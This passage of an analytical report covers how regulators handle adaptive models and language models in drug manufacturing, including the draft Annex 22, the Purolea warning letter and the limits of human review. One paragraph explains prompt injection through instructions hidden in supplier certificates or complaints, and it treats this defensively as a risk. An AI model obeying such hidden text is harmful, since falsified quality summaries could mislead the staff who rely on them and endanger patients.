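Waiting for the review to finish can be expensive. Dahlgren and colleagues point out that a continuous line that depends on the model would have to stop during the review, unless regulators had already accepted another way to control the line. Packaging World's *From Batch to Continuous Manufacturing* reports a similar complaint from Stephanie Krogmeier, then a regulatory director at Vertex, about the company's first continuously made drug. "The model always needs maintenance," she said, but new data meant filing a new model and waiting for another approval. The delay can also reduce safety, because the plant may have a better model ready but not be allowed to use it.

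A company can shorten the wait by having the regulator approve a post-approval change management protocol in advance. The protocol describes the planned change, the reasons for it, its risks, the studies the company will do and the results it must achieve. When the change is due, the company carries out the studies and submits the results through a faster route. Minor or repeated changes may not need further approval.

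A protocol for the blend model might cover any new lactose supplier. The company would measure at least 30 new blends, refit the model with the same PLS method and pre-processing, and show a typical error of no more than 1 point on fresh samples of every approved lactose. If the technical work takes two months and a full review would take four, the protocol could cut the plant's wait for the new version from six months to about two. A switch to a neural network would be outside the protocol and need its own review.

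Another option is for the application to list the accuracy and precision that the method must achieve, instead of the software version and pre-processing steps. Dahlgren and colleagues argue that many updates would then need no filing, because the company would confirm the required performance under its own quality system. This is attractive if the performance test is strict, but the regulator would have to trust the test data, which makes the rules on independent test data more important.

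Europe's revised rules on changes to approved medicines have applied since January 2026. Brendan Cuddy told O'Connell that they include a new article that gives such protocols a firm legal basis.

In comments to EMA on process models, the industry association EFPIA objected that applications might have to contain a lot of detail that companies' quality systems already manage. This would include a model maintenance protocol, even for medium-impact models. The objection is reasonable where a laboratory test also protects the patient, but the regulator has a much better reason to see the protocol when the model replaces that test.

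### The dispute over adaptive models

The draft Annex 22 would avoid some of these questions by excluding adaptive models from critical applications. It gives no reason for the exclusion, but the likely one is that an adaptive model's parameters change during use. A test on 299 cracked vials is evidence about the parameters the model had that day, and a week later the model may be using different ones to reject vials. The quality unit also can't reproduce an old decision unless the system has saved every intermediate version of the model.

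The exclusion covers only models that learn automatically. A company may retrain a model as often as it likes if people control each change and assess whether the new version needs a retest. Under the draft, a model retrained every five batches could count as a series of static models. The practical obstacle is the cost of testing and filing each version.

ISPE wants the annex to allow adaptive models where companies can justify them, and to set out the controls regulators expect. Its main argument is that excluding these models would hold back innovation, which is not very persuasive on its own because an inspector's first concern is the patient. The stronger argument is that frozen models degrade too, so keeping the tested model in use does not guarantee that its test results still hold. Gao and colleagues describe deploying static models as inadequate for their process, and their results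 support this.

That argument supports monitoring and regular updates more than automatic learning. The best measurements of model decay come from gas sensors and semiconductor chemicals, while one of Vertex's original sets of drug models was still working after more than three years. Gao and colleagues' model could also learn from a quality measurement for every batch, but many models in drug factories don't get measurements that regularly.

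As part of its review of the exclusion, EMA asked experts at the June 2026 workshop how the annex could accommodate adaptive models and how companies should validate them. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned EFPIA the session on regulatory routes for these models and ISPE the one on validation. Industry associations were due to lead all six topics on the open day, so EMA's drafting group will need to look to other sources for arguments against allowing adaptive models.

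### Adaptation within fixed limits

A middle course is to let a model adjust itself only within limits that the company has tested in advance. Medical devices provide a precedent, as FDA already accepts plans that define how an AI-enabled device may change. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* reports that a UK commission has recommended the same approach for these devices.

The main danger of updating a model in operation is that it learns to treat a fault as normal. Suppose a camera measures how high each stopper sits in its vial. The system compares each day's average height with a running average of earlier days, then moves the running average a tenth of the way (k = 0.1) towards the new value. If a worn part raises the stoppers by 0.01 mm a day, the running average follows, and the gap between it and the newest value settles at 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 mm. An alarm set at 0.3 mm never sounds.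 After 100 days, the stoppers sit 1 mm too high and may no longer seal the vials. With a fixed baseline, the alarm would have sounded after about a month.

The system fails because it learns from its own inputs, with nothing independent to correct it. Learning from laboratory results is much safer. If a worn feeder lowers the drug content, the laboratory measures the drop, and a blend model that adjusts its constant b₀ to match the laboratory results will show it too. Any error in the laboratory measurements would still carry over into the model.

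Fixed limits on adjustments restrict the remaining damage. The company could let b₀ move between 29 and 31, from its tested value of 30, and keep every other coefficient fixed. No adjustment could then change an estimate by more than 1 point. If the company also tightened its acceptance limits from 95–105% to 96–104%, a wrong adjustment alone could not cause an otherwise correct model to accept a blend outside the original limits. Because the model is linear, testing it with b₀ at 29 and at 31 covers every value in between. The new lactose would need a correction of 2.4 points, so b₀ would reach its limit. The system should then stop adjusting and alert a person.

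The limit has to apply to the total change since the last acceptance test, because a limit of 0.1 points a day would still permit a shift of 10 points in 100 days. The plant should also keep the original model running in the background. A growing gap between its estimates and the adjusted ones is a sign that something has changed, even if the adjusted estimates look fine. The plant should log each value of b₀ so that the quality unit can reproduce any result.

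With these controls, adjusting a single constant is little different from recalibrating a balance, and a final annex that banned it would be too strict. The same case is much harder to make for a neural network that updates millions of parameters, because small changes in parameters can cause large changes in some outputs, and testing two extreme versions does not cover the ones in between. Vial inspection is a particularly poor candidate for such updates because the network would learn from few confirmed defects and thousands of vials that it had itself accepted, including any cracked ones it had missed.

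## Language models and human review

The draft Annex 22 would keep language models and adaptive models out of critical applications. Drug companies already use language models for paperwork, though, and rely on people to catch the mistakes. The safety of this practice depends at least as much on the reviewers as on the models.

### What language models do in drug factories

Most current uses involve documents. IFPMA lists drafting reports and trend summaries, and searching a company's own records. Arora's *How Generative AI is Transforming Deviation Management* describes adding Microsoft Copilot to deviation handling, which involves much manual documentation and repeated review. Eli Lilly's slides, *Innovation Advancing GMP Applying AIML to Deviation Trend Analysis* (2026), show software that groups similar deviations and labels each group, so that experts can open a group and read its reports.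 Because such a tool compares many reports at once, it might have exposed the packaging site whose deviations were all rated medium or low.

Researchers are also applying language models to batch records. *From Paper to Structured JSON* (2026) describes a workflow in which AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps, turn paper batch records into structured data. *Benchmarking Local LLMs for Natural-Language-to-SQL Querying in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) tests models that turn ordinary questions, such as which batches took too long to dry, into database queries. These models run on consumer-grade computers, so a company could use them without sending its data to a supplier.

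The contract manufacturer Catalent has launched an AI tool, Qai, across its network. According to Pharma Manufacturing, Qai uses Microsoft's AI technology to analyse company data and speed up the search for root causes and corrective actions after deviations and complaints. Catalent expects fewer repeat deviations and faster reports, but it gave no performance figures and did not name the model Qai uses.

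Figures on how well models find root causes would be useful because the task is demanding. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, contrasts it with retrieving and summarising old deviations for a human investigator. A good score on retrieving and summarising is not evidence about how well a model finds root causes. The investigator loses a clue if a summary leaves out an old case, but if a model names the wrong cause and people believe it, the plant repairs the wrong machine and the defect comes back.

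### How a draft goes wrong

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every step it calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one. The probabilities reflect patterns in the training text and in the documents supplied with the request, so a sentence with a high probability can be false.

A language model drafting a report on a sterile filling run may write that the filter passed its integrity test even when the log contains no result for that test, because most such reports include a pass. According to *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment*, models can introduce errors even when the user supplies the source text to summarise.

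Omissions are harder to spot than invented facts. A reviewer can check a statement about a filter against the log, but if a cleaning procedure leaves out the limit on how long a dirty tank may stand, the reviewer will notice only if they know the limit belongs there.

*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, notes that a model's output may change with the wording of the request, the settings and the background information supplied. A model might classify the same deviation as minor once and major the next time, and a company that asked only once would not notice the inconsistency.

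The last problem is prompt injection, a deliberate attack in which someone hides an instruction in a document, such as a supplier's certificate or a complaint, to steer the model's summary. This can work because a model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, and can't reliably tell them apart. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* cites prompt injection among the risks of using language models in pharmaceutical supply chains. Limiting what the model can do reduces the harm. A model that can only propose text is much less dangerous than one that can close a deviation or change a supplier's status.

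### The Purolea warning letter

The best-documented failure so far happened at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small company that made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. The FDA inspected it from 28 to 30 October 2025 and sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on 2 April 2026.

Purolea told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA's rules. The agents had created its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. The rest of the quality system depends on these documents. A master record, for example, lists what workers must weigh and mix. FDA cited section 211.22(c), on the quality unit's responsibilities, because the company had not reviewed these documents to make sure that they were accurate and met GMP.

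The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed its products without process validation, which FDA requires under section 211.100. When they pointed this out, the company said it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent "never told" it.

By the time of the letter, Purolea had stopped making drugs and committed to stop distributing them. Some of its products were still on the market and within their expiry dates, so FDA asked how the company would verify that they met specifications. FDA also found Purolea's first response to the inspection inadequate because it lacked sufficient evidence of corrections. Purolea must notify the agency before it resumes production, and FDA advised it to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation. If the company uses AI for GMP work again, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation.

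According to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), the letter was the first in which FDA cited a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI in its GMP duties. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts it as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. Both can be right, since a letter can mention AI without objecting to a manufacturer's use of it.

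### How much of the failure was due to AI

AI isn't needed to explain most of what went wrong at Purolea. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the facility, and the loading-bay door opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outdoors. The company released finished products without testing them for microbes. It did not adequately test its ingredients, including those at high risk of containing a contaminant that has killed people elsewhere, and it trusted suppliers' certificates without checking that they were reliable. Its quality unit did not ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. FDA also classed the shingles and herpes products as unapproved new drugs.

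If Purolea had copied its specifications from another company's website, FDA could have cited the same section for the same lack of review. An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) likewise thought the warning letter did not mean the agency was against AI. In the letter, FDA also did not identify a specific error in any document that the AI agents wrote.

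AI probably made things worse in one respect, by giving a company with little apparent knowledge of GMP a set of official-looking documents. The company then took the tool's failure to mention a requirement as a sign that there wasn't one. A human consultant who wrote master production records would probably have mentioned process validation, though a bad one might not have. Purolea's account is the only evidence of what the agent left out, and perhaps nobody asked the agent about validation.

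The missing validation also shows a limit of FDA's remedy. Careful review of every AI-written document might not have revealed that nobody had done the validation study. A reviewer has to know the rules well enough to notice what is absent, and nobody at Purolea seems to have known them that well. The case is therefore weak evidence about language models in a competent quality unit, but it is a clear warning against using one to replace the expertise needed to check its output.

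### Why the draft annex excludes language models

The PIC/S draft excludes language models from critical work because it is limited to models with repeatable outputs. In non-critical work, qualified staff must always be responsible for ensuring that a language model's output suits its purpose.

The draft doesn't explain why repeatability should be the dividing line. Drapeau offers better reasons by taking four of the draft's own controls and showing how badly they fit a language model:

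- **Independent test data.** A company can't prove that its test cases were absent from training text that it never saw.
- **Explanations.** When someone asks a model why it gave an answer, it generates more text, which may not describe the calculation that produced the answer.
- **Confidence.** The probability of a token is not the probability that the statement is true, so a model can be wrong without any low score to trigger an "undecided".
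- **Change control.** A supplier can change a hosted model without the manufacturer noticing.

Companies can largely solve the first and last of these. They can write test cases from deviations that happened after the model's release and were never shared outside the company, and they can run a fixed copy of an open model on their own server. Confidence and explanation are harder. Companies can partly make up for the lack of an explanation by having the model quote the line of the batch record behind each statement. A person or a simple program can then check that the line exists and supports the statement. This helps a reviewer judge whether the answer is true, which is mainly what they need to know, although it doesn't show how the model reached it.

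### Repeatable answers can be wrong

A company can make a language model much more repeatable by changing one setting. The model gives each possible next token a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + … + e^(zₙ/T))

T is the temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less likely token. Suppose a draft has to state how long a solution may stand before filling, and the approved limit is 48 hours. The model gives "24" a score of 2 and "48" a score of 1, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The draft will contain the wrong limit 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% of the time at 0.5. As T approaches zero, this approaches 100%, so the output becomes repeatable but wrong.

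Repeatability still helps investigators reproduce an old answer, and it lets staff detect a changed model by running stored inputs each morning. But it applies only to identical inputs, and no two deviation reports are identical. A model could consistently give one grade to "the vials stood open for 40 minutes" and another to "vials open 40 min". Testing several wordings of the same event is a better check of consistency than running one wording 50 times.

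Even at zero temperature, a language model can give different outputs for the same input, because tiny rounding differences on a busy server can change which of two almost equally likely tokens it picks. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) is about removing this variation from a whole review process. Even if that succeeded, the current draft would still exclude language models, because it excludes them by name, although its stated reason for doing so would no longer apply.

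### The case for a rule based on risk

ISPE wants companies to be allowed to use language models in critical applications if they evaluate the models rigorously and justify the risk. It argues that the draft's division into critical and non-critical uses is too crude, and that the draft never defines the "direct impact" that this division depends on.

A language model could read handwritten weights from a scanned batch record, with software comparing each weight to the value that the balance stored. A model could also read the whole record and recommend whether to release the batch. The first use could count as critical because it affects data integrity, and the second surely would. If both count as critical, the draft would ban both, although the first has an independent check on every answer and the second has none. ISPE would instead build on the three impact classes in the ICH guide.

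IFPMA calls the draft's wording very prescriptive and restrictive, and is concerned that other countries may adopt it through PIC/S. It also suspects that regulators hold digital systems to a higher standard than people because they are less familiar with the systems. Drapeau points out that people also give different answers to the same question on different days, and that GMP deals with this through training, procedures and monitoring.

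The comparison with people is fair but incomplete, because one model used at ten sites can make the same mistake at all of them, while ten separate investigators will make partly different mistakes. A shared mistake is easier to correct once found, but by then it may be in hundreds of reports.

ISPE's suggested measures for generated text also need improvement. They include relevance (whether the output fits the context) and coherence (whether it is logically consistent), but the false sentence about the filter is both relevant and coherent. For GMP documents, it is more useful to measure the share of statements that the records support and the share of required content that the draft includes.

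ISPE is right that risk is a better dividing line than repeatability, and Cuddy's comments to O'Connell suggest that the drafting group may agree. But how well a rule based on risk works depends on the quality of the evidence that companies provide.

### Guardrails and the questions at EMA's workshop

Guardrails are software checks on a model's inputs and outputs. An input guardrail might block a document that appears to contain a hidden instruction. An output guardrail might check that every number in a draft appears in the batch data, that every cited procedure exists and that every required heading has text under it.

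EMA said the workshop of 30 June 2026 was meant to shape a risk-based approach to generative AI. It asked experts how far guardrails can reliably prevent, detect or contain invented data and wrong recommendations, and what should happen when a guardrail fails or detects uncertainty. It also asked how much human oversight is still needed once guardrails are in place, and how guardrails can stay effective when the model changes.

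EMA also asked more sceptical questions, including what validation data, stress tests and failure analyses would justify relying on guardrails, and whether the experts could demonstrate that theirs worked. It asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough, and whether guardrails might sometimes take so much effort that a company should not use the model at all. The EMA agenda lists a speaker from the Parenteral Drug Association, an industry body, for the session on technical reliability, and speakers from EFPIA for the sessions on human oversight and on limits.

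EMA expected a report from the workshop but appears to have published neither the report nor a revised draft by early December 2026, so the exclusion is still the published position.

The answer to EMA's first question depends on the kind of error. A program can catch an invented batch number by looking it up. It is much worse at catching a real number in the wrong place, such as tank 3's temperature reported for tank 4, or a claim that a worn seal caused a leak when the records show only that the seal was worn and there was a leak. It can detect a missing section only if someone has listed that section as required.

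The errors that get past a guardrail are likely to be subtle ones that reviewers also miss more often, which reduces the protection that guardrails add to human review. Suppose 2% of drafts contain an error and a guardrail catches 90% of those, leaving 0.2%. If reviewers catch 80% of the remaining errors, 0.04% of drafts are signed off with an error. If they catch only half, the figure is 0.1%, two and a half times as high.

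### What reviewers catch

Suppose a company without a guardrail produces 10,000 drafts a year, 2% contain an error, and reviewers catch 80% of those errors. Of the 200 faulty drafts, reviewers send 160 back for correction and sign the other 40, or 0.4% of all drafts.

Reviewers who catch 80% of errors overall may catch far fewer of one type. If 160 of the 200 errors are altered facts, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 40 are omissions, of which they catch 40%, they still catch 80% overall (144 + 16 = 160). Omissions then rise from 20% of the errors in the drafts to 60% (24 of 40) of those in the signed documents.

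Little direct evidence exists on how well people review AI-written GMP documents, so the best measurements come from other work. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) asked students to look for errors planted in a spreadsheet. People working alone found 63% of them, and groups of three found 83%. If every error had been equally easy to find and the three had worked independently, they would have found about 95% (1 − 0.37³). Some errors are hard for everyone to find, so a second or third signature adds less protection than this calculation predicts.

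People also miss more errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer, so part of the effect comes from answering too fast. A plant can reduce haste by limiting how many drafts each reviewer has to review in a day.

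A wrong suggestion can impair human review more than rarity does. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82% to about 45%.

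A reviewer who checks a batch record with the original data and enough time may do better than someone reading a mammogram. But IFPMA suspects that over-reliance is more common with language models because their output seems human. It gives no figures, but the concern is reasonable because a fluent draft lacks the clumsy phrasing that can reveal a careless human author.

A better model can still reduce the number of signed errors, even if rarity and over-reliance lead reviewers to miss a larger share of them. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2% and reviewers become so relaxed that they catch only half the errors, 0.1% of drafts are signed with an error, a quarter of the earlier figure. The danger is that reviewers relax when the model has not improved. At a 2% error rate and a 50% catch rate, 1% of signed drafts are wrong.

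### Authority to sign and ability to check

In the Purolea letter, FDA requires an authorised member of the quality unit to clear any AI output. This makes that person accountable, but it doesn't establish how many errors they will find. US rules also require staff to have suitable education, training and experience, but even a well-trained reviewer can miss a third of the errors.

The draft Annex 22 requires a company that tests a model less to monitor the person who makes the decision. Bhandari, writing in Pharmaceutical Online, considers this monitoring harder than testing the model, because most teams know much more about testing software than about showing that a person reviews consistently.

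Drapeau proposes a practical way to qualify human reviewers, based on the aseptic process simulation. In that test, operators on a sterile line fill containers with a nutrient liquid instead of the drug, and the result depends on both the people and the equipment. A company would qualify each reviewer for a particular system, version and task. The reviewer would have to find planted errors, such as an invented reference, an unsupported cause or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. The company would reassess the reviewer's qualification after any material change to the model.

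This is much better than a general course on AI risks, but a short test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. A reviewer who finds 40 of 50 planted errors has a catch rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67 to 89%. The test will probably also overstate the reviewer's usual catch rate, because people look harder when they know errors are present and when errors are common. A company could get a more accurate figure by planting an occasional error in routine drafts, as airport security does with false images of weapons in X-rayed bags. The software would have to reveal and remove each planted error as soon as the reviewer finished, because a false statement left in a real batch record would itself be a serious violation.

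### Evidence that would justify a critical use

*Large language models in healthcare quality management* finds that the evidence on pharmaceutical quality work comes mainly from industry reports, and calls the scarcity of peer-reviewed validation a critical gap. It cites one study that tested 16 language models on turning written descriptions of 20 business processes into formal diagrams; the results varied. It also cites Nelson and Aguero, who recommend limiting language models in pharmaceutical supply chains to clerical work on historical data, with mandatory human checks.

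The database benchmark is closer to factory work, but a query is easier to grade than an investigation because it returns either the right batches or the wrong ones. A regulator would most need the error rate of GMP documents that a language model drafted and a qualified person then approved, but nobody appears to have published it.

To measure it, a company could take recent deviations, have the model draft each report several times from differently worded notes, and send one draft through normal review. Experts who did not know which reports came from the model would then check the signed versions against the raw data, counting invented facts, omissions and unsupported conclusions separately. The company would do the same with human-written reports to get the human baseline that the draft Annex 22 requires.

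The number of model reports a company must test depends heavily on the error rate in human reports. If 5% of signed human reports contain a serious error, 59 signed model reports with no serious errors would show, with 95% confidence, that the new process has an error rate below 5%. If a critical use allows no more than one wrong report in 1,000, the company needs 2,995 reports without an error. A plant that writes 40 investigation reports a month would take more than six years to produce that many, and the supplier would have replaced the model several times by then.

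It is very hard to justify, with the data that one plant can collect, using a language model to recommend batch release when nobody independently checks the record. A model that copies weights from a scanned page is a much better first candidate for use without such a check. Every weight it copies can be compared with the balance's own record, so the plant could have thousands of test results within weeks.
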